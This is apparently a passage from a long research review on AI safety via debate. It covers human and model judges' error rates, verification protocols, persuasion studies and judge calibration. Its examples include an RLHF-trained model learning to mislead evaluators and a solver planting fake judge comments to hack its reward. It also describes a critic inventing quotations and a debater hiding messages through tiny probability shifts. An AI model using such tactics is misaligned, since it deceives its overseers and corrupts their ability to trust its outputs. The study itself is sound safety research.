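Training rewards whatever wins, so a debater that sometimes gets away with a false claim on one kind of question will learn to raise that kind more often, even if it doesn't know why the judge makes these mistakes. An honest opponent also influences where the dispute goes, so the real figure will usually lie between the two extremes. But the judge's past record may be a poor guide to it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that AI agents are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones, so a reviewer who reliably catches colleagues' mistakes could still miss many of an AI's.

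Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions, such as those people normally receive, from the induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. His rule uses one of these distributions as μ, and either choice causes problems.

With the natural distribution, Bob's 1% allowance covers all 100 bad questions, so he can correct the judge whenever Alice leads the debate to one of them. But he can also use it to overwrite 100 correct answers. If the topic of the debate accounts for less than 1% of ordinary questions, he can overwrite every relevant answer, and an honest Alice cannot win.

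Wei Dai raised this problem with an analogy in a comment on Irving's post. In the analogy, the judge is an oracle that knows whether any given program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. The answers relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of the answers the oracle could give, so Bob could reject all of them. Wei Dai asked whether Bob chooses after seeing the question under debate. In the version with Cliff he does, because the organisers freeze the copy at that point.

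With the induced distribution, Bob can overwrite only 1% of the questions that come up in debates. If the debaters have steered most disputes to the judge's errors, that is far too few to cover them, and the assumption that the judge is wrong at most 1% of the time is false. One practical advantage of the induced distribution is that developers can observe it by running the trained debaters. They could look for kinds of question that come up unusually often and ask specialists to examine those first. They would have to keep looking, because further training can change what the debaters ask.

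### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai also asked how an experiment could measure ε, since many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare with the judge's. Irving replied that in some fields, teams with more expertise and more time give more accurate answers. Comparing a judge's ordinary verdicts with those teams' answers would give some idea of ε if developers also knew μ, which he says is hard to determine.

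Comparing a judge's answers with those of specialists can find only the errors that the specialists don't share. If a judge is wrong on 5% of questions and the specialists make the same mistake on two fifths of those, the comparison will show an error rate of 3%. Test questions with known answers could improve the estimate, to the extent that they resemble the questions in dispute.

Irving's other suggestion is to set ε as high as a project can tolerate. Developers would raise it until Alice wins too few debates for the work to make progress, then lower it slightly. He admits that this option "isn't amazing". Developers would learn how much error their conclusions can withstand, but not how much error their judges make. If a project can tolerate an ε of 2% and its judges are wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee does not apply, and the procedure would not reveal this.

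Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, thought the theory of human error needed to be much more complex. People make more mistakes when they are tired or rushed, or when a task is hard for them in particular. Some of these mistakes are close to random, but manipulation can produce errors in a predictable direction, and a single ε does not distinguish between these kinds of error.

### Checks that people can carry out wrongly

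People also make mistakes when they know exactly what to check. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc treat the human as a fallible verifier who can make only a limited number of checks on an AI system's claim. The person has no second AI system to point out errors.

The main example is a conference organiser who wants to know whether a schedule has any conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. The organiser then picks requirements at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. If a speaker has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15, a correct check of that requirement will find the conflict, however well the system argues.

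The review can go wrong in two ways:

- **False pass:** the organiser checks a requirement that holds and misses a conflict elsewhere. The probability that a correctly executed check passes a false claim is at most q.
- **Checking error:** the organiser misreads the records. The probability of carrying out a check correctly is at least c.

Together, these limits give the highest probability that a false claim passes a check:

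q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by 1/q̄. The organiser accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they will tolerate of accepting a false claim. They reject it as soon as a check fails or time runs out.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the claim is false, the organiser accepts it with probability at most δ, whatever strategy the AI system uses. If the claim is true and there is enough time to collect the evidence, the organiser accepts it with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed, where a is the probability that the system gives an adequate answer.

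These guarantees conflict. Suppose a claim is true only if 1,000 requirements all hold, and a reviewer checks 59 of them at random. The reviewer never misses a violation in a requirement they check, but reports one that isn't there in 1% of checks.

| The claim | Calculation | Chance of passing all 59 checks |
|---|---|---|
| False, with 50 requirements violated | 0.95⁵⁹ | About 5%, ignoring false alarms |
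| True | 0.99⁵⁹ | About 55% |
| False, with one requirement violated | 0.999⁵⁹ | About 94%, ignoring false alarms |

Fifty-nine checks are enough to catch a claim that is wrong in many places, but they also reject almost half of all true claims. If the false alarms are random, a second look at each failed check would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.01% per check, and more than 99% of true claims would pass. A second look would not help reviewers who misunderstand the requirement, because they would make the same mistake again.

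When just one requirement is violated, the checks find it only about 6% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, the reviewer would have to check about 950 of the 1,000 requirements. If each check had a 1% chance of a false alarm and the reviewer repeated none of them, a true claim would pass them all about once in 14,000 reviews. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is right 90% of the time. To keep the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%, that reviewer would need more than 300 passed checks, but has time for only 20.

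Stronger checks leave more room for mistakes by the reviewer. In another of their examples, a false claim passes a correctly executed check at most 20% of the time, and the reviewer becomes slightly less reliable with each check. Any number of checks from 2 to 11 keeps the risk of accepting a false claim below 10% and the risk of rejecting a true one below 20%.

All of this depends on c, which nobody has yet measured for human reviewers. An average success rate is not enough, because c must hold at every point in the conversation and against every strategy, including one where the AI system supplies accurate records in a form that makes them harder to check. A judge who lacks expertise may have a c close to zero on some questions, in which case q̄ is close to 1 and a passed check provides almost no assurance. Most arguments also lack a complete list of requirements to draw from.

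Zhang and colleagues' simulations with language models suggest that a verifier's acceptance can become a less reliable sign of correctness as questions get harder. The model acting as verifier asked questions without following the protocol. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. The verifier may have lacked the knowledge to check the harder claims. A stronger pair did better on the same exam, with Gemini 3.1 Pro accepting 73% of GPT-5.5's correct answers and 37% of its wrong ones.

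### Misleading a judge who reaches the right verdict

A judge who gets every verdict right can still come away with false beliefs. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win with many different sets of true claims, and can choose among them for reasons other than winning. In their example, a debater who correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the judge was not asked to decide. If the judge believes this and it is false, the mistake does not count towards ε.

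Holland and colleagues study this in the 2023 protocol, where a debater reports a probability at each step. Suppose the debater shifts every report slightly up to hint at one hidden message, or slightly down to hint at another. The opponent cannot successfully challenge a very small shift, so the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the hints accumulate, like tosses of a biased coin. Nobody could tell from a few tosses whether a coin lands heads 51% or 49% of the time, but after 10,000 tosses, guessing from the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

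As a partial remedy, they let the opponent challenge a pattern of reports as well as a single one. The judge averages the debater's deviations over a window of recent rounds, so shifts in the same direction add up and random ones mostly cancel. Longer windows expose smaller shifts but give the judge more work.

The mathematical result measures how much information about the hidden message reaches the judge. It does not show that people would notice or believe the hints. The check looks for numerical drift, so it would not catch a debater who states every probability accurately but leaves out the evidence that the bridge was well maintained.

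### Human input in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. UK AISI's 2025 sketch of one shows how much would depend on the judge. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely.
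3. The error rate stays low during use, because training continues.
4. An agent with that error rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The case for the second claim depends partly on good human input. The judge in training would be a model that simulates people, so the sketch needs limits on how far people's judgements systematically depart from reality and how far the simulation systematically departs from those judgements. Random errors matter less because UK AISI expects them to cancel out during training.

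Developers could look for systematic error by running trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where they can compare verdicts with known answers. But the results might not carry over to fields without known answers, where developers can only look for familiar biases. UK AISI also says it is unclear how low the error would have to be.

The sketch makes the problem easier by limiting what the agent does. It leaves out questions that involve value judgements, on which UK AISI expects people to be more biased. But research has its own biases, and people who hope a new safety method will work may be too easily convinced that it does. The sketch also assumes a setting where a few mistakes do little damage. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and 0.1% of them are wrong, it will make about ten mistakes, and the case holds only if it would take many more than ten to cause serious harm. To be cautious,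 UK AISI assumes that every mistake is as harmful as it could be.

The sketch adds repeated debates for the agent's final research papers, and a paper is accepted only if the judges find it true in every debate. Repetition guards against random mistakes by the judges, but not against an error they always miss.

UK AISI expects getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. It suggests giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get wrong. Irving's overwriting rule is meant to block such claims, but it works only if developers can say how often judges are wrong about the questions debaters choose to raise.

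## Which arguments win when the judge cannot check them?

Judges who can't check an argument still have to pick a winner, and they may rely on how the argument sounds. A debater can therefore exploit a judge's systematic errors through presentation, as well as by steering the dispute towards questions the judge tends to get wrong.

### Jargon, length and speaking order

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested the effect of presentation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026). They used detective stories with known culprits. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts of the story. Each of 369 people read one debate and decided who was guilty. In most debates, one side used one of four rhetorical devices:

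- **jargon:** technical or legal-sounding terms that add nothing to the argument
- **length:** a longer case than the opponent's
- **anchoring:** an appeal to people's tendency to give too much weight to what they heard first
- **fallacies:** flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options

The researchers gave the devices to the true side in some debates and the false side in others, to separate the devices' effect from the effect of being right. On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Moving a device from one side of a debate to the other would therefore change each side's chance of winning by about 17 points.

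The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant, because only a fraction of participants saw each device. The experiment shows that the devices worked as a group, but not which worked best.

The average effect may also be larger than these devices would usually have. Before the study, Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six language models and kept it only if the manipulation moved at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and none the other way. The 8.6-point average is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of an arbitrary piece of jargon. It is more relevant to a debater in training, because training also selects for whatever has worked on a judge.

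Only 30% of participants identified the manipulated side afterwards. They had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other participants. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected an argument may have been more willing to call it biased.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63% of debates when right and 59% when wrong, so telling the truth made little difference. Speaking order may not fully explain the gap in accuracy, because the experiment used only four stories and the order within each story never changed. The two stories in which the true side spoke first could have been easier. The researchers also made the task hard by choosing as the innocent suspect the one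 that readers of each story had most often thought guilty. Even so, accuracy was far lower than in debates about hidden stories.

Some judges relied on physical evidence, which was a better guide than presentation. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. This might not hold for other subjects, or even for other detective stories, but it suggests that judges do better when they can find something in the argument that bears directly on the answer.

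### How approval selects for hidden errors

Liu and colleagues told their debaters which devices to use, so their experiment does not show that training would produce such arguments. There is still reason to expect that it would, because training rewards whatever the judge approves, including mistakes the judge misses.

Suppose that half of a system's answers are right. Of its wrong answers, 90% have a flaw that the judge can usually see, and 10% have a flaw that is usually hidden from the judge. The judge approves 90% of the right answers, 5% of the wrong answers with a visible flaw and 80% of those with a hidden flaw. Altogether, the judge approves 12.5% of the wrong answers:

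0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125

The system then trains to produce answers like the approved ones. Hidden flaws made up only 10% of its wrong answers, but they make up 64% of the wrong answers that the judge approved. If the system's new mistakes have the same proportions, the judge will approve about 53% of them:

0.36 × 0.05 + 0.64 × 0.8 ≈ 0.53

This happens even though the judge is as careful as before.

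Selection also favours right answers. In this example, 88% of the approved answers are right, compared with half of the original ones, so training on them should make the system more accurate overall. But this works only if the system can produce right answers and the judge can recognise them. Otherwise, training can reward answers almost entirely for sounding right.

### Did RLHF teach models to mislead people?

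*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provided early evidence of this from people. Wen and colleagues asked people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which. These judges mainly lacked time rather than expertise. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long text, with the text in front of them. Ten students with experience in the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

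The researchers ran the experiment on the text questions twice, each time with a different reward model standing in for human approval during training. One reward model had learned from people's judgements of similar answers, and the other from people's general preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
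| Text questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Text questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly more correct. Their wrong answers to the text questions contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, a program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the benchmark's. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easier to find.

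The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and tested them slightly more, so they had not become careless. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, and those models' wrong outputs misled people much less often. This supports the idea that an imperfect reward caused the problem.

Later work has weakened part of this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the texts to a small fraction of their length. For about 87% of the questions, the model could not have worked out the right answer from what remained. The reward model received none of the text, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

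Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the text questions with a newer model, giving both it and the reward model the full texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model showed no sign of earning higher rewards while getting worse at the task. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other version. They do not dispute that training on human approval can give models an incentive to mislead, but they think the original experiment probably exaggerated the effect.

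The programming result is harder to dismiss. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues say in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of their critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues reply there that developers with less computing power often cut texts short. They had hidden the texts from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long article either.

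Their reply partly applies to judges who lack expertise, since they too may have little to judge by except how an argument sounds. But a highly capable AI system would have read the text and could know the right answer. On the text questions, neither group tested a model that had all the information it needed and was trained to win the approval of a judge who lacked that information. The programming task comes closer, because the model saw most of the problems in full and its reward depended on only two simple tests.

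### More claims, fewer of them accurate

A much larger experiment also suggests that selecting for persuasion can reduce accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. In one part of the study, a second model predicted which of at least twelve possible replies would be most persuasive, and the first model sent that one. For the open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale of agreement and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

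These changes are small, but nobody had asked the models to be less accurate. Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The number of factual claims predicted success better than inaccuracy did. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any other strategy they tried, but the most persuasive models also became less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78% under the others. It made more than 25 claims per conversation.

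These conversations were about political opinions, which have no correct answer to score against, and they had no opponent to challenge the claims. In a debate, an opponent could expose some of the false ones. But a short debate may not allow time to answer 25 claims, and a judge who cannot check them may go by how many there are.

Training a model to sound pleasant can also make it less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) reports that training five models to sound warmer raised their error rates by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad.

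Some evidence suggests that hearing both sides helps. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people accepted more of a model's answers as correct when they could read its reasoning or an explanation. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against an answer. But these explanations did not come from systems competing for approval, and competition could make the criticism less honest too.

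### Training against an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested what happens when a critic trains alongside the system it criticises. The system was a model learning to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself, acted as the judge and received no training. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces the human evaluator. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

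In the baseline, a solver called Alice wrote a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was right. In the debate version, a critic called Bob responded to the solution before the judge decided. Bob's reward fell as Alice won more votes across repeated runs of the judge. The same model played Alice and Bob.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy eventually fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system learns to score highly without doing the task well. Alice began inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge, and 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

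With Bob, the judge stayed good at telling right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy did not decline. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. Kenton and colleagues consider the steadier accuracy more important than the two-point gain, because when nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

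The benefit depended on limiting the length of the critic's arguments. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then penalised him for exceeding a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. However, a tight limit may leave a critic too few words to explain a subtle error.

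Bob still argued dishonestly despite the limits. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of the problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, he invented quotations and falsely said that Alice had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Alice's accuracy still held up better with Bob than without him, and Kenton and colleagues do not fully understand why. Training against a dishonest critic may produce a better solver, but that would not help a judge decide which of the two to believe on a particular question.

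Wells and colleagues (2026) had less success with a similar design and easier problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues are also cautious about applying their result to people. Their judge and debaters were similar models with similar training, so a person supervising a far more capable system might fail in different ways. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and plausible but wrong arguments may be harder to recognise in subjects without them. The experiment would match practice more closely if developers used each generation of models to judge the next, but people would then need some other reason to trust the judges.

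### A critic as a brake

An experiment with images, updated from one in the original debate proposal, suggests a more modest explanation of how an opponent helps. The judge is a small neural network that has to say what a picture shows after seeing only 4 of its 36 squares. In one version, a single adviser sees the whole picture, chooses an answer and reveals the four squares that best support it. In the debate version, an opponent chooses two of the four.

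The researchers first trained the judge on random squares, then varied how hard the adviser searched for convincing ones. With the strongest adviser, accuracy was 3 to 23 points lower than with one who revealed squares at random, depending on the set of pictures. When the adviser had an opponent, accuracy stayed within about four points of the random-square result. With the strongest advisers, debate was 5 to 23 points more accurate than a single adviser.

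But a much simpler method, averaging the judge's verdicts over every possible choice of four squares with no adviser or opponent selecting the evidence, did nearly as well. Debate beat this average by less than three points at best, and by less than one point on four of the six sets of pictures. When the researchers instead trained the judge on squares that the debaters or adviser had chosen, debate had no meaningful advantage over a single adviser.

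The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the adviser away from rare combinations of squares that fooled the judge. It did little to help the judge interpret the picture. Something similar may have happened in the mathematics experiment, since Kenton and colleagues suspect that Alice peaked higher because the judge stayed accurate for longer.

A restraint on misleading debaters would still be useful to a judge who lacks expertise, especially as showing that judge a random sample of the evidence is unlikely to help. Random squares usually point towards the right answer in these pictures, but random lines from a technical paper would tell a layperson very little. The debaters in this experiment also made no verbal arguments, so it could not test whether a good explanation helps.

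### Errors in AI-produced safety research

Hidden errors are especially dangerous when nobody can safely find them by trial and error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI, May 2026) applies this concern to alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. One proposal is for AI agents to do much of this research and help assess whether the next generation of agents is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

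Their argument starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success and where people's judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about what a powerful system will do in the world. If agents learn such tasks from human approval, the errors left in their work will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

Reviewers could miss other errors because a human researcher would be unlikely to make them. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tests whether a model is scheming (covertly pursuing a goal) and gives the test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

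Reviewers can reach the wrong conclusion when they combine studies, even if each study is sound on its own terms. Suppose ten studies all suggest a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they all depend on the same assumption and it has a 10% chance of being false. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions, and the amount of research they produce could make those shared assumptions hard to trace.

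Human research also has blind spots. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science often corrects such mistakes, but they worry that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

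The best reply is that selection can also work in the reviewers' favour. A critic rewarded for exposing errors benefits most from finding those the reviewer would otherwise miss. If it trains alongside the agents, it can learn to find new kinds of mistake as the old ones disappear. The mathematics experiment gives this reply some support, because the judge stayed accurate for much longer when a critic was also training.

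The reply is convincing for errors like the revealing file name, which a reviewer can recognise once a critic mentions it. It is less convincing when a critic and an author disagree about whether ten studies share a doubtful assumption, because deciding who is right takes expertise. Bowkis and colleagues think existing forms of debate have no good way to handle evidence connected like this.

Finding an error and convincing a judge of it can also be very different skills. When Kenton and colleagues separately trained Bob using the right answers, he learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones accurately. But he made only slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth.

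## Do judges know when they are out of their depth?

Judges who cannot follow an argument can still avoid a wrong verdict by saying so. Developers can then set the question aside or give it to someone better qualified. This works only if judges are less sure of their wrong verdicts than of their right ones. In experiments they usually are less sure, but only slightly, and some kinds of ignorance may not cause them any doubt.

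### Calibration and confidence sensitivity

Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated judge is right on 80% of the verdicts they give at 80% confidence. Confidence sensitivity is how well a judge's confidence separates their right verdicts from the wrong ones. A judge can be well calibrated but have poor confidence sensitivity, or the reverse.

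Suppose Maya and Tom each judge 100 debates between two answers, and each gets 60 right. Maya says she is 80% confident every time. Tom says he is 75% confident in 40 of his verdicts, and 30 of those are right. He says he is 50% confident in the other 60, and 30 of those are right.

To measure calibration, sort a judge's verdicts into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

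calibration error = Σ (group's share of all verdicts) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Maya has only one group, so her error is |0.80 − 0.60|, or 0.20. Tom's confidence matches his accuracy in both his groups, so his error is 0.

To measure sensitivity, pair every right verdict with every wrong one and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

sensitivity = (pairs where the right verdict has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

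A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Maya scores 0.5 because all her pairs are tied. Tom has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. The right verdict has higher confidence in 900 of them and ties in 1,200:

(900 + 600) / 2,400 = 0.625

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) use these two measures in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, calling them expected calibration error and area under the curve.

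Developers can use Tom's confidence, but not Maya's, to decide which verdicts to set aside. If they drop the verdicts Tom gave with 50% confidence, they keep 40, of which 75% are right. A confidence cut-off can't improve Maya's results because it would keep all her verdicts or none.

Two more judges, each with 60 right verdicts, show that the measures are independent. Ruth gives her confidence as 60% every time. Omar's right and wrong verdicts fall into the same two groups as Tom's, but he says 95% where Tom says 75%, and 85% where Tom says 50%.

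| Judge | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 80% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Tom | 75% on 40, 50% on 60 | 0 | 0.625 |
| Ruth | 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Omar | 95% on 40, 85% on 60 | 0.29 | 0.625 |

Ruth's confidence doesn't help developers decide which of her verdicts to trust, even though she is perfectly calibrated. Omar is badly overconfident, but developers who tested him on questions with known answers would learn that he is right only about half the time when he says he is 85% confident. They could then use his confidence as effectively as Tom's. Sensitivity therefore matters more than calibration for finding the questions that are beyond a judge.

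Both scores also depend on the questions. Someone who can tell when they are likely to be wrong about their own profession may not be able to tell when they are likely to be wrong about quantum physics.

### Why people overrate what they know

In a 1999 study, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people on logical reasoning, grammar and humour and asked how well they thought they had done. People in the bottom quarter put themselves at the 62nd percentile. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports that they overestimated by 50 points, which puts their true average near the 12th percentile.

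Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people need the same skills to recognise good work as to produce it (summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch 2026). The judge who believes that odd numbers are prime makes this mistake, and fails to notice it, because they do not know the definition of a prime number.

Critics reply that much of this pattern would appear even if unskilled people were no worse than others at judging their own ability. Suppose everyone guesses they are at the 62nd percentile, whatever their score. The bottom quarter would overrate themselves by about 50 points and the top quarter would underrate themselves by about 25, even though nobody has less insight into their own ability than anyone else. Luck adds to the effect, because some people in the bottom quarter just had a bad day, and their opinion of their usual ability may be reasonable.

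Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, agrees with the critics that the effect is largely a statistical artefact. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, note that later studies found the same pattern in large samples, including one of 3,543 people. When they modelled that sample and allowed for luck in the scores, people's estimates still rose too little with their skill, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone in a group, so it cannot show that unskilled people have less insight than skilled ones.

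On either account, a weak judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are out of their depth. The dispute matters more for choosing judges. If Kruger and Dunning are right, more skilled judges should also be better at recognising their limits. If everyone has equally poor insight, more skilled judges will make fewer mistakes but will be no better at noticing them.

People also overrate how well they understand how things work. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out step by step how the devices worked. Afterwards, people lowered their ratings. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, probably because people can easily tell whether a name comes to mind.

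If the same holds for debates, judges will notice a missing fact more often than a missing concept. Someone who doesn't know when Concorde entered service is usually aware of it, but someone who half understands buoyancy may feel sure about the iceberg puzzle until they have to explain it. Few of the US trial judges who supported their role as gatekeepers could explain an error rate, so they may have had a similar illusion about scientific method.

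### Experts outside their own field

Mars argues that expertise can keep people from noticing what they don't know. Experts learn to recognise patterns quickly, and within their field they are right to trust that recognition. But a problem from another field can look familiar because it uses the same vocabulary, even when its causes are different. "Equilibrium", for example, means one thing in chemistry and another in economics. An expert misled in this way feels none of the uncertainty that would normally prompt a check, while a novice finds everything unfamiliar and is more cautious. Thinking harder may not help, because the expert will reason with concepts from the wrong field.

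Mars predicts that experts in this situation will do worse than novices. If so, a clever specialist from a neighbouring field could be a worse debate judge than a layperson. But Mars presents a theory without new data, and some of the older supporting studies are indirect. In one, Philip Tetlock followed political and economic forecasters for twenty years and found that they did little better than chance, and that the most famous did worse than the less famous. Forecasting is hard even within one's own field, so this is weak evidence of how experts perform outside theirs. Linus Pauling's campaign for vitamin C fits the theory better, but it is a single case.

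*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that the ability to evaluate arguments might carry over between fields, even though expertise often doesn't. Researchers could test this by giving the same judges debates in several fields and measuring their accuracy and confidence in each.

### How AI answers affect confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people can tell when a language model is wrong. Across their two main experiments, 301 people read a model's answers and explanations for multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Few of the people given multiple-choice questions had the specialist knowledge to answer them unaided. The researchers also measured the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer. Participants could not see this probability.

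People's estimates had a sensitivity of about 0.59 to 0.60, depending on the model, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The models' internal confidence was therefore a much better guide to which answers were wrong than their explanations were.

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations and how sure they sounded. Long explanations typically ran to 115 words and short ones to 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". People were more confident in the model's answer when the explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them recognise errors. Their sensitivity was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase.

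People did respond sensibly to the model's expressions of doubt. When the researchers selected cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's calibration and sensitivity improved. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Knowing this would still help a judge decide when to abstain, but a debater trained only to win has little reason to tell the judge that it is unsure.

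Fernandes and colleagues studied how well people judge their own work with AI. In their first study, 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. They got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 for an earlier sample of 3,543 people without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right. Using a model, the researchers estimated that the ChatGPT users' tendency to overrate themselves was about twice that of the earlier sample.

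The second study did not replicate the result of that comparison between two separate samples. It had its own group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate self-assessment.

| Second study | Average score out of 20 | Average estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Using AI improved people's scores and raised their estimates of those scores by about the same amount. The evidence therefore shows that people using AI overrate themselves, but not that AI makes this worse. Sensitivity also barely differed, at 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without. Both figures are close to Tom's, so people's confidence on individual questions would have been a weak but useful guide to which answers to check.

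The usual link between low skill and overconfidence weakened among the AI users and disappeared in the researchers' model. Fernandes and colleagues warn that this may not mean better self-knowledge. ChatGPT scored about 13.7 on its own, and 59% of participants in the first study described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the questions and accepting its answers. People who do this will get similar scores whatever their own ability, and may be equally unaware of how well they did.

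People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overrated their scores slightly more in both studies. The correlation was weak, and people may have overestimated their own knowledge.

Such overconfidence may arise because fluent AI answers remove the feeling of difficulty that normally makes people stop and check. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds this pattern especially among novices. Users can also adopt an AI system's confidence. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the AI's expressed confidence, and stayed high after the system was removed.

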